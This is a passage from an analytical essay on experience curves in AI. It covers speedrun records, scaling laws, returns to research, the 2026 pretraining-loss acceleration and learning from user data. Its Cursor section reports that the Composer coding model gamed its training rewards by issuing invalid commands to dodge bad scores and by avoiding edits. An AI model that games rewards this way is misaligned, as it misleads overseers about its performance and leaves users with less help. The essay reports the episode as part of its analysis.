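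This also explains why progress was so fast in the first eight months. Most of the first 20 records updated a 2019-style model with existing research. Gundlach finds that the speedrun's roughly 30-fold gain, spread over the years since GPT-2, amounts to about 1.6-fold a year. The later records, which saved about 1.4% each, depended more on new ideas, a third of which were invented in the competition itself.

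The contestants made progress mainly by changing the procedure, not by getting better at carrying it out. By October 2025, training used 0.73 billion tokens of text, down from 10 billion in the original. Gundlach estimates that doing the same operations faster sped up training only about 1.1-fold over the whole competition, and that the rest of the gain came from needing fewer operations. The equivalent in a factory would be a new design that needs far fewer parts, rather than workers who assemble the old one faster.

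The money involved makes it even harder to regard the improvement as a by-product of production. METR interviewed two frequent contestants, whose answers implied that a 1% gain takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. At $24 an hour for the computer, a run of 1.43 minutes costs 57 cents, so a 1% gain saves about half a cent per run. A manufacturer would not spend $2,500 for that saving on a product nobody buys. People do it for the prestige, and because a method that works on a small model may work on a large one. For example, developers have used Muon to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

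### Trial runs as the real repetitions

One could object that this counts the wrong training runs. A laboratory that trains one large model a year may train thousands of small ones first, and its staff could be learning from those much as Wright's workers learned from building airframes. Karpathy develops nanochat this way, testing ideas on a smaller model that takes about five minutes to train.

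Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows how many trial runs a record can require. For two weeks, the company let two AI agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, work on a version of the speedrun in which only the optimizer and related settings may change. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. The agents made about 10,000 runs, which would take up only a line or two in the official log, and cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

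Repetition alone was not enough to keep the agents improving, because they depended on people for ideas. They were good at combining published methods and tuning the settings, but when Prime Intellect required them to try only new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline. Contra-Muon, one of the methods behind the final record, came from a human contestant, and Claude found it only because a restart made it look at the latest submissions again. The runs were still necessary, since neither agent could have known which combination of methods worked without testing it.

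More runs can also produce false signs of progress. Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, so the best of many attempts will look like an improvement even if nothing has changed. METR asked several AI agents to improve on the speedrun's 78th record. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make steady progress, but METR found no gain when it retested the final versions they produced. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did find real improvements.

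Laboratories could count their trial runs, but these are attempts in Muth's sense, so a curve drawn against them would measure the returns to research. Some learning by doing does occur, though. An AI system called Station found that the speedrun's compiled code had not been applying one of its settings for months. Another record, described in *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026), saved 5.1 seconds with a new way of representing pairs of tokens and half a second by fixing a bug that an earlier record had introduced. Both faults resemble the defects in the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, but fixing them accounts for only a small part of the speedrun's gain.

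They may matter more in very large runs. Karpathy learned from nanochat that settings tuned on small models do not carry over reliably and have to be checked at full size. Engineers may therefore learn things from a large run that they could not learn from any number of small ones. But large runs are too few and too varied to produce a reliable curve, even with full access to a developer's records.

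The speedrun may also understate how much research has improved the training of large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, can account for less than a 100-fold efficiency gain in small models between 2012 and 2023, while an earlier estimate put the overall gain at 22,000-fold. Based on their experiments, they attribute much of the difference to methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The speedrun repeats an old result from a small model, so it captures little of that advantage.

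### Scaling laws are a different kind of curve

AI research has another well-known power law, and it is easy to mistake for an experience curve. A neural scaling law relates the loss of one model to the resources that went into training it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, when a developer divides the computation well between model size and data,

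loss = k × (computation)^(−0.05)

where k is a constant. Doubling the computation multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a reduction of about 3.4%.

Computation in this formula means the computation for one training run, excluding past runs. The scaling law therefore predicts the same loss for one laboratory's first model and another's hundredth if they use the same method, data and computation. Learning by doing or research would lower k, while using more computation moves a developer along the curve without changing it. Contestants in the speedrun look for methods that reach a fixed loss of 3.28 with less computation.

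The two are easy to confuse in data for a whole industry. Imagine a developer that trains one model a year, each with five times the computation of the last. If the latest run used an amount C, then all its runs so far have used

C × (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 1.25C

after the first few years. Cumulative computation is always 1.25 times that of the latest run, so the loss falls as the same power of either one. Plotted against everything the developer has ever spent on training, the scaling law looks exactly like an experience curve with a learning rate of 3.4%. Yet the developer may have learned nothing, and a newcomer who copied its method and bought the same computation would get the same loss at the first attempt.

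Training another model with the same amount of computation as an earlier one would separate the two effects. The scaling law predicts no change in loss in that case, so any improvement would have to come from better methods or data.

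## Research: algorithmic gains against cumulative effort

Researchers find better methods and data, and their work accumulates much as a factory's output does. AI might therefore follow an experience curve based on cumulative research rather than chips made or tokens served. Economists already use an equation for this relationship to study whether new ideas are getting harder to find.

### From research to an experience curve

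The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software as well:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is efficiency, I is the research done per year and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as efficiency rises. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that the same amount of research produces. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done at the same time. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and doubling the research done in a year yields less than twice the progress.

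The experience curve follows in a few steps. Set λ to 1, write the growth rate as (1/A) × dA/dt and multiply both sides by A^β:

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = θI

Summed over time, the left side becomes A^β/β and the right side becomes θ times cumulative research. (There is also a constant, which stops mattering once A is far above its starting level.) Therefore

A ∝ (cumulative research)^(1/β)

The cost of reaching a fixed result is proportional to 1/A, so this is Wright's law with cumulative research in place of cumulative production. The learning exponent r, which economists call the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. It equals λ/β, or 1/β when λ is 1. The search theory of McNerney and colleagues has the same form, with attempts in place of research and β equal to γd, so tightly connected designs have low returns to research.

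If algorithmic efficiency triples every year while cumulative research doubles, then r = ln 3 / ln 2 = 1.58, and the cost of a fixed result falls by 67% with each doubling of research (the learning rate). If half of the logarithmic gain came from other causes, research raised efficiency by a factor of only √3, or 1.73, a year. In that case r is 0.79 and the learning rate is 42%.

The equation's predictions differ from a time trend's when yearly research stops growing. Suppose cumulative research has been doubling every year, so the latest year accounts for half of all the research ever done, and yearly research then stays flat. Cumulative research grows by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. With r at 1.58, efficiency improves 1.9-fold, then 1.6-fold, then 1.4-fold, whereas a time trend would predict that it triples each year.

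The equation does not include production. But sales help pay for research, so a curve plotted against sales can reflect the effect of research.

### Falling productivity, high returns

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They found research effort rising and productivity per researcher falling sharply across industries, products and firms. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each contributed less than one eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

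An 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years for about forty years, it doubled some 20 times, which makes r nearly 5. Chip research got much harder, but each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of density. Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, not that r is low.

For the US economy as a whole, the returns look far lower. Productivity, meaning output for given amounts of labor and capital, grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15%. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1, so r is about 0.32. (This happens to match Wright's exponent for airframes.)

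When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the same data with a different method, they got an r of about 0.25. They also tested whether research input mattered at all by setting λ to zero, which removes the effect of research from the equation. They could not reject this version (p = 0.13). Research and productivity had risen so closely together (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of figures held about as much information on their separate effects as three unrelated observations would. Someone who already believes that research drives productivity can use the estimate of r, but the data provide little evidence for that belief.

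The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. Sahal's equivalence applies here too, because one can calculate this ratio for any two steady trends.

### Chess engines and other software

Computer chess offers a better test, because research effort there did not simply rise in step with efficiency. Volunteers develop Stockfish, a free chess program, and test proposed changes by having versions play each other on a shared network of computers called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day as the research input. Because this number includes tests of changes that failed, which the log of the NanoGPT speedrun leaves out, it is close to a count of attempts in Muth's sense. They calculated efficiency from 255 measurements of playing strength between 2013 and 2024, counting a gain of 99 rating points as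 a doubling because doubling the computer's speed would add roughly that much.

They estimated r at 0.83 (standard error 0.15). The estimate of λ was 0.39, so doubling the number of tests in a day speeds up progress by only about 31%. This time, dropping research from the equation made the fit significantly worse (p = 0.004). When they fitted both versions to the first 80% of the data, the one with research also predicted the rest only slightly better. Volunteers may run more tests when the program is improving quickly, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for that. Still, nobody sells Stockfish, so this is good evidence that a product can improve with cumulative research when there is no production to learn from.

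For Stockfish, dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of daily tests (23%) would have given an r of about 2.4, nearly three times the better estimate. This shortcut works when research has been growing steadily for a long time, because cumulative research then grows at the same rate as yearly research. But in the Stockfish data, the total number of tests since 2013 grew much faster than the number per day.

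Erdil and colleagues had only one overall rate of improvement for each of four other fields. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each field.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
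| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and it is more efficient when it needs fewer trials. SAT solvers search for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints.

SAT solvers have the highest r, although computer vision improved much faster, because the number of researchers publishing on them grew much more slowly. That number grew by about 9% a year, according to the growth rates behind these estimates, while the number publishing on computer vision with deep learning nearly doubled every year. As with milk, r is high because a moderate rate of progress is divided by a slow rate of growth. The rate of progress for SAT solvers is also a rough inference from a finding that better algorithms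 had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

The interval lies entirely above 1 only for SAT solvers. In this model, a value above 1 means that AI doing all its own research would progress ever faster, even on fixed hardware.

### What counts as research input

Counting authors is convenient, but the estimate of r depends on which authors one counts. Erdil and colleagues counted only those in the part of computer vision that uses deep learning, which was new and growing from a small base. Counting everyone in computer vision, which is decades older, would probably have shown slower growth in research and given a higher r. Neither choice is clearly right, because people outside deep learning may have contributed ideas, but many of them were working on something else.

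Spending overstates growth in research effort when laboratories compete for the same few experts, because part of a larger budget goes to higher salaries. Bloom and colleagues divided spending by wages to correct for this, but a laboratory's next hire may not be as good as its average researcher. Patent counts depend on patent law, and researchers have used them to measure research output as well as input.

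In AI, computing power for experiments is a major input in its own right. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that combines the two:

rate of progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The value of r depends heavily on how research inputs are weighted. If efficiency triples, research staff grows by half and experiment compute grows fourfold each year, r is 2.7 when only staff counts, 0.79 when only compute counts, and 1.3 with Greenblatt's weights.

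The formula assumes that a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If the elasticity is high, extra researchers can largely compensate for having few chips. At zero, the laboratory needs researchers and chips in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks, so the scarcer input limits progress.

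In their first model, which used total research compute, compute and labor appeared to be strong substitutes. The second accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed to learn about the largest models, and the estimated substitutability fell to about zero. Suppose that a laboratory's research compute grows fourfold while its largest training runs grow fivefold. It can then run 20% fewer experiments at full size than before. If those are the experiments that matter, its real research input has fallen.

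Whitfill and Wu had little data on wages and research compute, and two reasonable definitions gave them opposite answers about whether compute bottlenecks research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls the evidence on such bottlenecks shaky. This matters for the experience curve because, if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is near zero, years of extra hiring alone would increase measured research effort without improving the technology.

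### Estimates for language models

For language models, recent work mostly gives yearly rates of improvement rather than values of r. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three similar rates. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4-fold in 2025. *The Price of Progress* derived a rate of roughly 3-fold from the prices of open-weight models. The agreement gives only limited reassurance, because the first figure concerns training and the third concerns inference, where developers can save money by making models smaller.

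The rate of efficiency gains also depends on the goal. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) estimates gains of about 4.5-fold a year for practical tasks such as writing software, but somewhat under 3-fold for reducing loss alone, partly because developers had turned their attention to later stages of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of 10-fold annual gains inside AI companies.

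A direct experiment by Patel and Han (2026) gives an estimate at the low end. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they took a published training method and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Judging by the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

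The table converts these rates into returns to research. Nobody publishes the growth of cumulative research on language models, so it shows two possibilities.

| Source of the rate | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if cumulative research doubles yearly | r if it quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Epoch AI | 2.8-fold | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 |
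| *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, practical tasks | 4.5-fold | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Rumors cited by Davidson | 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Even the lowest of these estimates implies a learning rate of about 27%, above the typical rate for manufacturing. But they all attribute the whole gain to research on algorithms and data, and some of it may come from growth in computing power.

### A few changes that pay off at scale

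Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to 103 Transformers and 127 other language models. The Transformer design cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7, which was around 20% of the total algorithmic gain on a logarithmic scale and equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. According to a summary by MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, larger amounts of computation had improved performance more than better algorithms had, and algorithmic progress had neither sped up nor slowed down. If research effort was growing over the same period, that constant rate means research productivity was falling, as Bloom and colleagues found in other fields.

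In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments and found much more uneven gains. They took a small Transformer and reversed one improvement at a time, such as the choice of optimizer or the way the model keeps track of word order. Most changes reduced computation by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separately measured improvements over an older design predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in computation, but together they produced only a 7.9-fold reduction. Combining the benefits claimed in individual papers can therefore greatly overstate progress.

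They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach an easy target than the LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modeling before it, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The gains from improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 did not grow in this way. The other change whose benefit grew with scale was the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, which was to spend less of any extra computation on larger models and more on additional text.

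Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the amounts of computation used in 2023 and estimated that the switch to the Transformer was worth a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the logarithmic gain they could account for. The extrapolation is long, because their largest model had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. The result also conflicts with the 20% that Ho and colleagues assigned to the Transformer. Ho and colleagues used real models of many sizes, but better algorithms and more computation arrived together in that record, making their effects hard to separate. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues separated the two, but only at very small sizes.

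If the experiments are right, some of the apparent returns to research came from buying more chips. A method discovered in 2017 became more valuable each year as training runs grew, with no further research. The training computation of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a steady rise in efficiency could reflect that growth. This is a reason to credit some of the logarithmic gain to causes other than research, as in the example where r fell from 1.58 to 0.79.

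Davidson argues that the correction is smaller for companies that measure their progress every year. In a hypothetical example, a company's 2025 methods would have needed 3.3 times as much computation to match its 2026 model. If the company had used the 2026 methods with only its 2025 amount of computation, their advantage would have been 2.5-fold. Using the second figure lowers r by about a quarter. The bias becomes serious when comparing methods many years apart, as most published estimates do.

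### Can large jumps be learning?

Learning by doing poorly describes progress that depends on two big changes, since practice with LSTMs would not have produced a Transformer. Two events in a decade are also far too few to fit a curve, whatever the horizontal axis measures.

But the Transformer itself combined many smaller steps. Its central mechanism, attention, came from translation research in 2014, and other essential parts came from work on image recognition and on making training more stable. Patel and Han add that research on model design may have contributed most by making large training runs possible at all. As runs grow, training becomes unstable and chips run out of memory, and engineers solve these problems one by one. Estimates of efficiency at a fixed size capture little of this work, but without it nobody could have reached the sizes at which the Transformer's advantage became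 so large.

The Chinchilla correction is closer still to learning from experience, because finding the better rule took hundreds of training runs, much as a factory might discover only after many batches that a standard setting is wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had published the earlier rule in 2020. Later researchers traced its error to the use of small models, a parameter count that left some parameters out, and a training warm-up period that did not vary with model size.

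The research equation also allows for jumps. The version that Erdil and colleagues fitted to Stockfish treats research as a series of draws that usually bring a small gain and occasionally a very large one. More draws bring more large gains on average. Stockfish had such a jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network for judging positions. However, simulations of the fitted model seldom produced a comparable jump, and the researchers deliberately chose a fitting period that included the 2020 one. A model like this can give a sensible average rate of progress over several decades but be of little use for predicting the next three years.

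The reply therefore supports the idea that progress depends on cumulative research, but it gives much less support to the idea that progress comes from production. Researchers invented attention while studying machine translation, not while serving customers, and the Chinchilla correction came from experimental training runs. The engineering of large training runs is the best candidate for learning from production, because a developer encounters the engineering problems while making a model it intends to sell.

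### The acceleration of 2026

If progress follows cumulative research, a sudden acceleration needs an explanation, because cumulative totals change slowly. OpenAI recently published figures that appear to show one in the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same held-out sample of its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

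More research alone is not a believable explanation for the new pace. As a rough calculation, if each doubling of computation or of algorithmic efficiency lowers the loss by the same amount, and the two together supplied one doubling a year before 2026, the new pace requires seven doublings a year. If research had to supply them all, cumulative research would have to grow 21-fold in a year with r at 1.58, and about 460-fold with r at 0.79. In the first case, a laboratory whose cumulative research had been doubling yearly would have to do 40 times as much research as in the year before.

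Larger training runs must have helped, and timing may explain much of the rest. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Research may have accumulated at an ordinary pace but could not affect the loss until OpenAI trained a large new model. If the faster decline lasted about nine months, the average from late 2022 onwards was about 0.047 a year, twice the earlier rate rather than seven times. If this explanation is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has applied the accumulated research, whereas a lasting rise in research input would keep it going.

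The measurements may exaggerate the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later fall look steeper.

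Loss also does not measure much of what research achieves. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broad indexes of capability. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much additional output improves their answers.

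Greater research input looks more plausible as an explanation for a milder acceleration at Anthropic. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for that lowers AI's share to less than half and makes extra compute a major cause. AI and compute both count as research input in the equation, so the dispute is over which kind grew.

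New methods are the main alternative to that explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. That would fit a single innovation that reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, which would mean higher returns to research rather than more research.

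OpenAI could answer much of this for its own models by publishing how much computation went into each of the 13 and how much it spent on experiments each year. Outsiders could then subtract the effect of larger training runs to find the gain from better methods and data, and compare that gain with the growth of research.

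## Deployment: does data from users improve the product?

Research improves AI whether or not anybody uses the result. Serving users may also improve it, because it gives a developer a record of what people ask for and how they react to the answers. If the developer trains its next model on that record, this is the most literal form of learning by doing in AI, since providing the product generates the data used to improve it. Companies call this cycle a data flywheel, in which use produces data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use.

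As a business strategy, the flywheel depends on four links:

1. Use yields data. The company can record what users do and has permission to learn from it.
2. The data improve the model. They contain something that the developer did not already know and can turn into better answers.
3. A better model attracts users. Customers notice the improvement, and it outweighs price and habit.
4. Rivals cannot get equally good data, either from their own users or from another source.

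Learning by doing requires only data from users and a way to improve the model with it. A service with a fixed number of users could learn this way for years. A lasting lead over competitors requires all four links, because rivals with equally good data would improve just as fast. A company that fails to pull ahead may therefore still have learned a lot from its users.

### Learning across users and within one user

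Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modeled competition between two firms that learn from their customers. In their model, experience makes the product worth more to customers but doesn't change the cost of producing it, whereas in older models of learning by doing, experience lowers that cost. Improvement from user data may therefore not show up in unit costs, so one has to look for it in error rates or in the price of a fixed level of performance.

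Hagiu and Wright distinguish between learning across users and learning within one user. Google Maps learns across users, since every driver's data improve the traffic predictions for all drivers. Google's Nest thermostat learns within one user, because it adapts to its household's habits. A chatbot that remembers a customer's past conversations does the same.

Total past use is a sensible measure of experience for an experience curve when data from each user improves the product for everyone. If each user's data improves the product only for that user, the better measure is how long each customer has stayed. A company that doubles its number of customers then doubles its total use, but no customer gets a better product. Switching also becomes harder over time, because a customer who leaves has to start again with a product that has no data about them.

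In the model of learning across users, the value of a firm's product to a customer is

value = s + f(N)

Here s is the product's value without any learning, N is the number of customers the firm has served so far, and f is the firm's learning function. The function rises with N up to a threshold, beyond which more data add nothing.

A firm with less data can still win if its product will eventually be better. Suppose that an incumbent's product is worth 10 to each customer every year and has stopped improving. An entrant's product is worth 8 in its first year, 9 in its second and 12 from the third year on. Both firms have the same costs, and the incumbent cuts its price to cost to keep its customers. The entrant then has to sell at 2 below cost in the first year and 1 below in the second, after which it can charge 2 above cost. If a year's delay reduces the value of a profit by 10%, entering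 is worth −2 − 0.9 + 16.2 = 13.3 per customer, so the entrant takes the market. If investors are so impatient that a year's delay halves the value, entering loses 1.5 per customer and the incumbent keeps the market.

The example assumes that customers don't have to guess what others will do. Hagiu and Wright show that they do have to guess when a product learns in both ways at once. A customer who expects to stay with a product because it adapts to them also wants it to have many other users, whose data will improve it later. People may then choose whichever product they expect others to choose. Google may benefit from this in search, even though users can switch to Bing for free.

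### How quickly the returns diminish

Basic statistics gives a reason to expect that each additional piece of data will help less than the one before. If a developer estimates what users want by averaging n independent responses, then

expected squared error = B² + σ²/n

where σ² measures how much individual responses vary and B is the bias, the gap between what the responses measure and what the developer wants to know. Without bias, the typical error is σ/√n. That is an experience curve with an exponent of 1/2, so each doubling of the data cuts the error by 29%. With bias, the curve flattens out. If B is 1 and σ is 10, going from 100 to 10,000 responses reduces the typical error only from 1.41 to 1.005.

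Whether more data help also depends on what the data are about. *Data Network Effects* (Schaefer and Sapi, 2019) describes a study by Bajari and colleagues of Amazon's demand forecasts. They found that forecasts for a product improved as Amazon observed that product for longer, with diminishing returns, but that observing more products in the same category made no noticeable difference.

The best causal evidence comes from a small German search engine, Cliqz. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that the researchers persuaded Cliqz to run in April 2020. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries from 12 amounts of data, ranging from all its records of past clicks down to a thousandth of them. Two research assistants and several hundred people recruited online rated the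 results for 493 of the queries at five of those amounts, without knowing which search engine or how much data had produced them.

| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches per week | Share of traffic | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levels off at about 20% of the data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Levels off at about 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Levels off at about 20% |
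| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still improving at 100% |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still improving at 100% |

The last fivefold increase in data, or 2.3 doublings, barely improved search quality for popular queries. Quality was still rising when the data ran out for rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic. A search engine that has learned all it can about each common query can therefore still benefit from growth, because growth brings in more data about rare ones.

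Klein and colleagues think their experiment understates the value of data. Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller data sets. The researchers also scaled down every click count in proportion, whereas a data set that was actually small would be noisier too. They had the same people rate Google's results, and Cliqz matched Google on popular queries but fell well behind on rare ones. Google's algorithm may explain part of that gap, and the experiment could not show whether Cliqz would have caught up if it had had Google's data. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing.

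An earlier study, *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017), appears to contradict these results. It studied the effects of changes in how long search engines kept personal records. Under pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut the period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut it from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. If the older records had been valuable, more searches should have failed after these cuts. As a sign of failed searches, Chiou and Tucker measured how often British users left a search engine for another search page, and they used engines that had not changed their policies as a comparison.

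They found no measurable loss of accuracy. In the two months after Bing's change, the share of visits going to a typical search page fell by 0.05 percentage points, compared with an average share of 0.85%. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a rise of more than about 3% of that average. The six-month estimate is much less precise and can't rule out a rise of about a quarter of the average.

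But the new policies mainly removed the internet addresses that linked searches to a person. Bing could still have learned from the searches without knowing who made them. Chiou and Tucker therefore tested the value of old personal histories, while Klein and colleagues tested the value of the total number of clicks. Both results can be true, especially since many searches concern recent events.

Recent personal data seem to improve search results. Schaefer and Sapi analyzed about 80 million searches that 29 million people made on Yahoo over 32 days in 2010. They counted a result as good if the user's last click was on the top link. Results for a given search term improved as more people searched for it, and they improved faster when Yahoo knew more about those people. A search engine can learn more from a click when it can connect it to the person's other interests. A company that collects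 several kinds of data can therefore gain a growing advantage even if one kind has diminishing returns. The evidence is observational, though, and search terms used by people Yahoo knew more about may have improved faster for other reasons.

Rivals can sometimes get the missing data from the market leader. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen studied a smaller Chinese search engine that received data from the country's largest one. Klein and colleagues report that clicks on the smaller engine's search suggestions fell by 4.6% when Lei's team cut off this data for a randomly chosen group of users. The loss was clear, but the engine kept most of its usefulness.

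### A coding model that learns from live use

Language models are harder to improve with user data than search engines are, because a click on a link is a simpler signal than a reaction to a page of text. Programming is a favorable case, since a programmer's decision to keep a model's code is a fairly clear sign that the code was useful. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has used such decisions to train two models: Tab, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole tasks.

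*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer. Software records how users respond to the current version and converts their responses into rewards. Engineers use the rewards to adjust the model's parameters, test that the new version hasn't become worse, and release it. A cycle uses billions of tokens and takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Speed matters because feedback is most useful when it concerns the version that engineers are about to change.

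In an A/B test, Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With live training, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. The versions ran at the same time, so a general improvement in technology cannot explain the difference. Few claims of learning by doing in AI have been tested this directly.

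The gains are modest, and they can't be converted into a learning rate because Jackson and colleagues do not report how much feedback produced them. If the amount of feedback doubled once, dissatisfied messages fell by 3.13% per doubling. If it doubled five times, they fell by about 0.6% per doubling. Both figures are far below the 20% typical of manufacturing, though the measures are hardly comparable, since many follow-up complaints may have nothing to do with the model's quality.

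Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer therefore learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Without a fix, the share of responses containing an edit would have dropped sharply. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

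The second failure casts doubt on the figure for edits that stay in the code. If a model attempts only easy edits, a larger share of them will stay, even if the model has become less useful. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain when the work is not done. The fall in messages expressing dissatisfaction is some evidence that users did benefit.

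Longer tasks will change how much a company can learn from a given amount of use. Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a person looks at the result. The developer will learn more from each reaction, because it concerns a finished piece of work, but will get fewer reactions per million tokens. Token counts could grow tenfold while the number of human judgments hardly changes, so tokens served would be a poor measure of experience even for a model that learns from its users.

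Much of Composer's ability also came from another company's model. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor used data from its users to refine Kimi K2.5, which any competitor could download.

Data from users evidently did not remove Cursor's need for far more computing power, and the company did not stay independent. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought it for $60 billion in August 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. The two companies had already worked together on Grok 4.5, released in July. In its announcement of the sale, Cursor (2026) emphasized access to SpaceX's computing power, which it expected to yield stronger and cheaper models.

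The sale may also weaken the link between a better model and more users. SpaceX has since renamed the product Grok Build. Ehsan (2026) notes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers had liked Cursor partly because it seemed not to favor any company's models, and that its prospects may depend on whether a rival keeps supplying it with models. Programmers could leave over lost neutrality or lost access to a rival's models, even while Composer improves.

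### When users reward the wrong thing

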